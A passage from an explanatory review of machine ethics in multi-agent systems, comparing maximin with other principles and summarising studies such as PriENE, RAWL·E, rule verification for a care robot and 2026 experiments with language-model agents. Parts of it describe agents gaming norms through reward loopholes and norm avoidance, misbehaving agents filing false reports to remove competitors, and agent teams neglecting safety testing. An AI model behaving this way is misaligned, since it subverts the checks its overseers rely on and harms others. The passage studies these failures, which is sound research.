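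Both conditions can hold for location sharing. An app seldom knows why someone wants to stay hidden, and in a few cases that person's life depends on it. But most of Gimli's decisions involve only the risk of mild embarrassment, and in those cases maximin could let one person's slight discomfort outweigh the convenience of twenty others.

*Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), an earlier version of the catalogue, adds that maximin can leave the most privileged groups far ahead as long as the worst-off gain something.

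The alternatives have problems too. Utilitarianism can justify sacrificing a minority. Egalitarianism needs a measure of equality, and Woodgate and Ajmeri note a long-running dispute over whether one measure suits every part of life. A do-no-harm rule gives no guidance when every option harms someone. Envy-freeness requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own, which isn't always possible when the goods are indivisible. It also fits the Times Square case poorly, because the same post affects both Frank and Harold and there are no separate shares to compare.

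Rawls meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society, and wrote in 1974 that it was not intended for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients. Rawls also measured people's positions by things like income and opportunities, partly to avoid comparing their satisfaction. Rawls's arguments therefore don't automatically justify using maximin in a phone app, though a designer may have other good reasons to use it.

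### What people choose

Rawls argued that people would choose principles favouring the worst-off if they did not know what their position in society would be. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this idea in the laboratory. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, describe the experiment and repeat it with AI agents.

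The original participants were students in 34 groups of five. They learned about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. After practice rounds with real money, each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The choice would affect everyone's pay, but nobody knew which income class a random draw would assign them to.

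Twenty-three groups chose to maximise the average income with a guaranteed minimum, and two chose a limit on the income gap. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income, and one chose to maximise the average without a guaranteed minimum. Seven failed to agree.

This is evidence against the prediction that people would choose maximin, at least among students dividing modest sums. It does not show that maximin is wrong, since a popular principle can be unjust. It also gives some support to Elessar, whose mixture of S and R is closer to the popular compromise than to pure maximin. The resemblance is imperfect because the compromise guarantees each person a minimum and Q does not, since a large enough advantage on S can outweigh any harm that R measures.

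Someone also has to choose the guaranteed minimum. In the Times Square example, a minimum of 1 for each person rules out telling only Grace, and the agent tells everyone. With a minimum of 0.25, all three options qualify, and telling only Grace has the highest total. With a minimum of 2, no option qualifies.

Deck and colleagues replaced the students with language-model agents, which took turns to speak and played for symbolic payoffs. Of 33 groups, 29 chose to maximise the average income with a guaranteed minimum, and three failed to agree. The students also favoured this rule, but their choices varied more. The agents' choices also depended on how the researchers built them. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with four of 33 with American models. When the researchers wrote the agents' personas in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared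 with four of 34 in English. If a designer used such agents to find out which rule stakeholders would accept, the results might reflect the choice of model more than the stakeholders' views.

### Combining the principles

If every principle fails in some cases, an agent might do better by using several. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) test this idea in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* with a method called PriENE. Their agents learn by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated world. Each agent can collect only one colour of berry, and some colours are more plentiful than others, but agents can throw berries to each other.

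After each action, a PriENE agent checks three measures of the whole society's well-being: the total (utilitarianism), the lowest individual level (maximin) and the sum of everyone's distances from the average (egalitarianism). It gives itself a positive sanction for each measure that improved and a negative one for each that worsened. It then adds the mean of the three sanctions to the ordinary reward for its own success, which represents egoism.

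Woodgate and Ajmeri compared PriENE with societies that each followed one principle. Their preliminary results include these averages:

| Society | Inequality (lower is better) | Fewest berries held by any agent | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
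| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE ranks first or second on all four measures, which no single principle does. Some of its leads are tiny, and Woodgate and Ajmeri don't report how much results varied between runs, so the order could change in a larger study. More surprisingly, the principles did poorly at producing the outcomes they aim for. The worst-off agent in the maximin society had barely more berries than the worst-off agent in the egoist society, and the worst-off agent fared best in the egalitarian society. Training agents on a principle evidently does not guarantee the outcome it describes.

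Averaging the sanctions also hides conflicts between the principles. Suppose three agents have well-being of 2, 2 and 20, and an action changes these to 1, 8 and 16. The total rises and inequality falls, but the worst-off agent loses half its well-being. If approval and disapproval count equally, the two positive sanctions outweigh the negative one, and the agent learns to repeat the action. The size of the loss makes no difference, because each sanction records only the direction of change.

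Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways to combine the sanctions, such as making the result negative whenever any principle gives a negative sanction. That would protect the worst-off agent here, but it would also block many useful actions. Choosing how to combine principles raises the same problem as choosing how to combine people's preferences.

Woodgate (2025) treats the influence of context on this choice as an open question in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral research. She also warns that building a single moral doctrine into AI may impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and plans to take stakeholders' own beliefs into account. One way to do this is to let the people affected choose the rule before they know whose privacy or pleasure will be at stake. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did roughly that. Each group had only five members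 and four principles to choose from, yet a fifth of the groups could not agree.

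## Can the approach work for agents that learn?

Elessar depends on norms that someone has written in advance. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into software, have long doubted that written rules are enough. The obvious alternative is for agents to learn norms, but they can learn bad ones as easily as good ones.

### What written rules miss

In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) call the symbolic reasoning of traditional agents "brittle". They object that such agents often need to know the norms beforehand, which is unrealistic when members come and go and the norms change.

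Even a few rules can conflict. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that helps someone with mild impairments at home. If a smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes unless the user doesn't agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

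These rules conflict if the user refuses help and a smoke alarm goes off moments later. They would also make the robot leave an unconscious person on the floor, because that person can't agree to anything. Calinescu and colleagues fix both problems by shortening the ban to one minute and applying it only to a responsive user. But the robot needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising an answer. Someone has to build that ability, and do the same for every other condition the rules mention.

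Adding rules to cover more exceptions also creates more chances for conflict. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) makes the same point about ethical theories with many principles. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and some conflicts involve more than two rules.

Calinescu and colleagues nevertheless use the robot to argue for explicit rules, because software can find both faults before the robot enters anyone's home. One program looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. Another checks all the rules against a list of harms to prevent and tasks the robot must still be able to do. A third compares the rules with a model of the robot's behaviour. In one design, the robot was slow to stop fetching ingredients after a fall, and this program produced a timeline in which the robot called for help too late. Carers,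 lawyers and users can also read the rule about consent and object to it, which they can't do with the millions of numbers in a neural network.

The software detects the case of the unconscious user only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to help such a person. It also can't verify that the robot's camera will recognise a fall. Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is hard to know when a set of rules is complete enough.

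Elessar is less vulnerable to a missing exception, since its agents may break a norm when the values at stake justify it. But anyone who wants to predict what an Elessar agent will do must then check its norms and also the value preferences and utilities, which are harder to get right than the norms.

### Rewarding help for the worst-off

RAWL·E agents start without norms and use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method PriENE agents also use. Woodgate and colleagues add 0.4 to an agent's reward when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent.

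They describe the matching penalty in two ways. In their equation, an agent loses 0.4 if the worst-off agent's well-being falls. In their account of the experiment, it loses 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent but did something else. The second version is far more demanding because it requires an agent to help whenever it can, not just to avoid making things worse.

The main test also resembles PriENE's, with agents that gather, eat and throw berries. Here, each of four agents can pick berries only in its own allotment of a community garden, and some allotments have more berries than others. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. The researchers ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps and compared RAWL·E with learning agents that earned a reward for throwing berries but no bonus for helping the worst-off.

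| Average result | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being of any agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E halved the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one agent has everything), and raised the lowest well-being by half. The worst-off agent therefore ended up better supplied, but the increase in the fewest berries eaten by any agent was not statistically significant, and the effect on how long the society lasted was negligible.

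The rewards help explain the result. A baseline agent earns 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent earns only 0.8 for eating, because the researchers lowered some of its rewards to offset the bonus. It earns 0.9 for throwing a berry that helps the worst-off agent, which is more than it earns for eating. The two societies therefore differ in both the bonus and the lower rewards. A third society with the lower rewards but no bonus would show how much of the improvement comes from maximin.

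The published settings also don't fit the results. Agents start with 5 units of health and lose 0.01 per step, so they could live for 500 steps without eating, and none should die in a 50-step episode. At least one published setting must differ from the one the researchers used. The code is public, so the discrepancy should be easy to resolve.

RAWL·E also changes what a norm is. The system records each agent's behaviour as if-then rules, and it counts a rule as a norm when at least 90% of the agents share it, which in a society of four means all of them. One such rule is that an agent with high health and a medium supply of berries throws one when a neighbour's well-being is low. People can read these rules, which recovers some of the advantage of explicit norms. But a neural network chooses the actions, and the system records the rules afterwards. The rules describe shared habits and create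 no obligations between agents, unlike Frank's promise, which gives Grace a claim on him.

Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple. Their agents can also see everyone's well-being exactly, which Frank's phone can't. And because the reward combines ethics with the agent's other goals in one number, a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in the other. An agent that gains 0.8 for finding a berry and loses 0.4 for neglecting the worst-off still has a net reward of 0.4. Woodgate and colleagues suggest adding explicit measures to prevent unethical outcomes, which would bring back some of the written rules.

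### How a learner can game its norms

Like PriENE's sanctions, the bonus in RAWL·E's equation doesn't depend on the size of a change, which creates a loophole. Suppose an agent could reduce the worst-off agent's well-being by five units in one step and then restore it one unit at a time. It would lose 0.4 once and gain 0.4 five times, for a net gain of 1.6, even though the worst-off agent would end up where it started. This can't happen in the berry garden, where agents can't take berries from each other, but it could in a more complex setting.

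Making the bonus proportional to the change would close the loophole but create another problem. RAWL·E is meant to change which strategy is best for an agent, and in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that bonuses of roughly this form leave the best strategy unchanged.

Agents can also game explicit norms. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) studies "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what its designer wanted. An agent may be able to change the circumstances so that a norm no longer applies. For example, Frank's promise to Grace applies only when he is away from home. If Gimli could edit Frank's home address, it could change the address to Times Square, and the promise would not apply there.

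Alcaraz's test cases distinguish an agent that switches off a norm itself from one that benefits when something else switches it off. They also vary whether the agent could have reached its goal while following every norm. These distinctions matter because using a genuine exception is not cheating. Missing exceptions are also harder to fix in a learning agent, because each new exception gives it another possible way to avoid a norm.

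Alcaraz's own system combines the two approaches. An agent learns how to act through reinforcement learning, while advisers representing different stakeholders argue over whether each norm applies. People still have to write the norms, although Alcaraz offers an algorithm for extracting the reasons why a norm does or doesn't apply.

### Learning what people do and what they ought to do

Woodgate and colleagues built maximin into the reward for a philosophical reason. Many systems learn how to behave from what people already do or prefer. But the fact that people do something doesn't show that they ought to, a point usually credited to David Hume. If a society's norms are bad, a system that learns from them will help preserve them.

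Suppose a family expects its daughters, but not its sons, to report where they are. An agent that learned from sanctions would adopt this double standard, because only the daughters would be scolded for failing to report.

Elessar also weighs the daughters' own values, so it wouldn't simply copy this norm. But if a daughter has grown up believing her privacy matters little, she may give it a low weight, and Elessar would then protect it less. The priority Elessar gives the worst-off can't correct for this because it relies on the same weights.

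Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, makes a similar objection to systems that learn norms purely from data. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. With different users, it might have learned better views, but only by luck. Olson argues that norm learners need moral guard rails, which are abstract principles, such as one against harming others, that data cannot override.

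Olson also proposes a test in which researchers would train a system on ordinary moral judgements and then on the same judgements reversed. The retraining should change the system's judgements about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but not its judgement that hitting people with a bat is wrong.

A RAWL·E agent might pass part of this test, since bad examples from its neighbours wouldn't remove its bonus for helping the worst-off. It would fail the part that requires a justification, because it can't give one.

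Building in maximin answers the narrow objection, because the agent no longer takes its ethical standard from other people's behaviour. But the designer now chooses the standard, both by selecting maximin and by deciding that well-being consists of health and berries. Olson concedes that encoded principles may simply give the people who encode them a higher status than everyone else, but replies that the principles should be too abstract to depend much on any one society's outlook. A principle against harm fits that description better than maximin, which almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose.

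Still, moving the choice to the designer has the advantage that anyone can dispute it. Maximin is a short, published rule, whereas a norm that a system has learned from thousands of examples may go unnoticed.

### Agents that can read norms

Language-model agents, which use a model such as Claude or GPT to decide what to do, can read norms in plain language and may also recognise unwritten exceptions. Savarimuthu and colleagues imagine a robot looking after a child under three who asks for a large pair of scissors. The robot has only general norms, but it uses its language model to infer that fetching the scissors would break two of them. It suggests safety scissors instead, with the mother's permission.

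This flexibility reduces certainty. Chopra, in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, contrasts the "hard guardrails" of formal norms with the "soft guardrails" of natural language, which is ambiguous. Language models can also be wrong about what the norms are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that the models make cultures look more alike than they are.

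Nobody appears to have published a test of Elessar, Exanna or RAWL·E on language-model agents. But several studies from 2026 test related ideas.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues gave ten agents a shared stock of fish without telling them how their choices would affect their payoffs. The agents could punish each other at some loss to themselves, see how well others were doing and vote on a norm for the group. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

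The researchers then removed parts of this arrangement. Societies with neither the vote nor information about others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only the information lasted 17.6, and those with only the vote lasted 27.1. This suggests an explicit shared norm can help more than learning from successful neighbours, but the benefit depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds, while those using two other models lasted 32.3. All these models are now well behind the best available.

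A norm also needs enforcement, and the Elessar paper suggests sanctions as a defence against agents that exploit others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that agents can exploit the sanctions too. They simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a fishery, with half the agents well behaved and half not. Agents could report each other for breaking norms, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused. Some of the badly behaved agents had learned only from bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they still filed false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

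The most reliable remedy gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that a checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily false reports count. Each false report counts more than the last. When k is 3, an agent with three confirmed reports and two false ones sees its reputation fall from a starting value of 0.67 to 0.33. If every report counted equally, it would be 0.63. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Exanna's agents have no such defence because they never sanction each other dishonestly.

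Ajmeri's approach also usually gives each person their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, across 77 scenarios. In some, agents arranged a group meal or trip for 4 to 16 people, one of whom had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

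The separate agents' main difficulty was timing. In at least 94% of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but that agent had the request in view when it acted in only 47–67%. Written rules against overriding other people's choices helped somewhat. Blocking orders and bookings until the agent had read its messages seemed to help more. When the researchers reran failed attempts with Claude Opus 5, the agents met the request 73% of the time with this check and 46% of the time without any changes.

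None of these agents used Elessar's decision rule, so the results don't count directly against it. But Elessar's simulation gave the deciding agent everyone's preferences, the same advantage the single agent had here. If Gimli posts before reading Harold's wishes, they can't affect the decision.

Separate agents can do well with the right instructions. In a simulated clinic, the researchers told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With Claude Opus 5, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

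More general instructions may have less effect, especially if no particular agent has to carry them out. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a project manager and eight programmers, all Claude agents, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than for software built by one agent. Teams were also less likely than single agents to test the finished system and to fix the dangers they found.

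Across the models tested, a written safety specification raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 15 percentage points over an ordinary team. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Elessar's norms can already record who is responsible, because each one names a subject who owes something, but the norms that RAWL·E agents learn have no place for this information.
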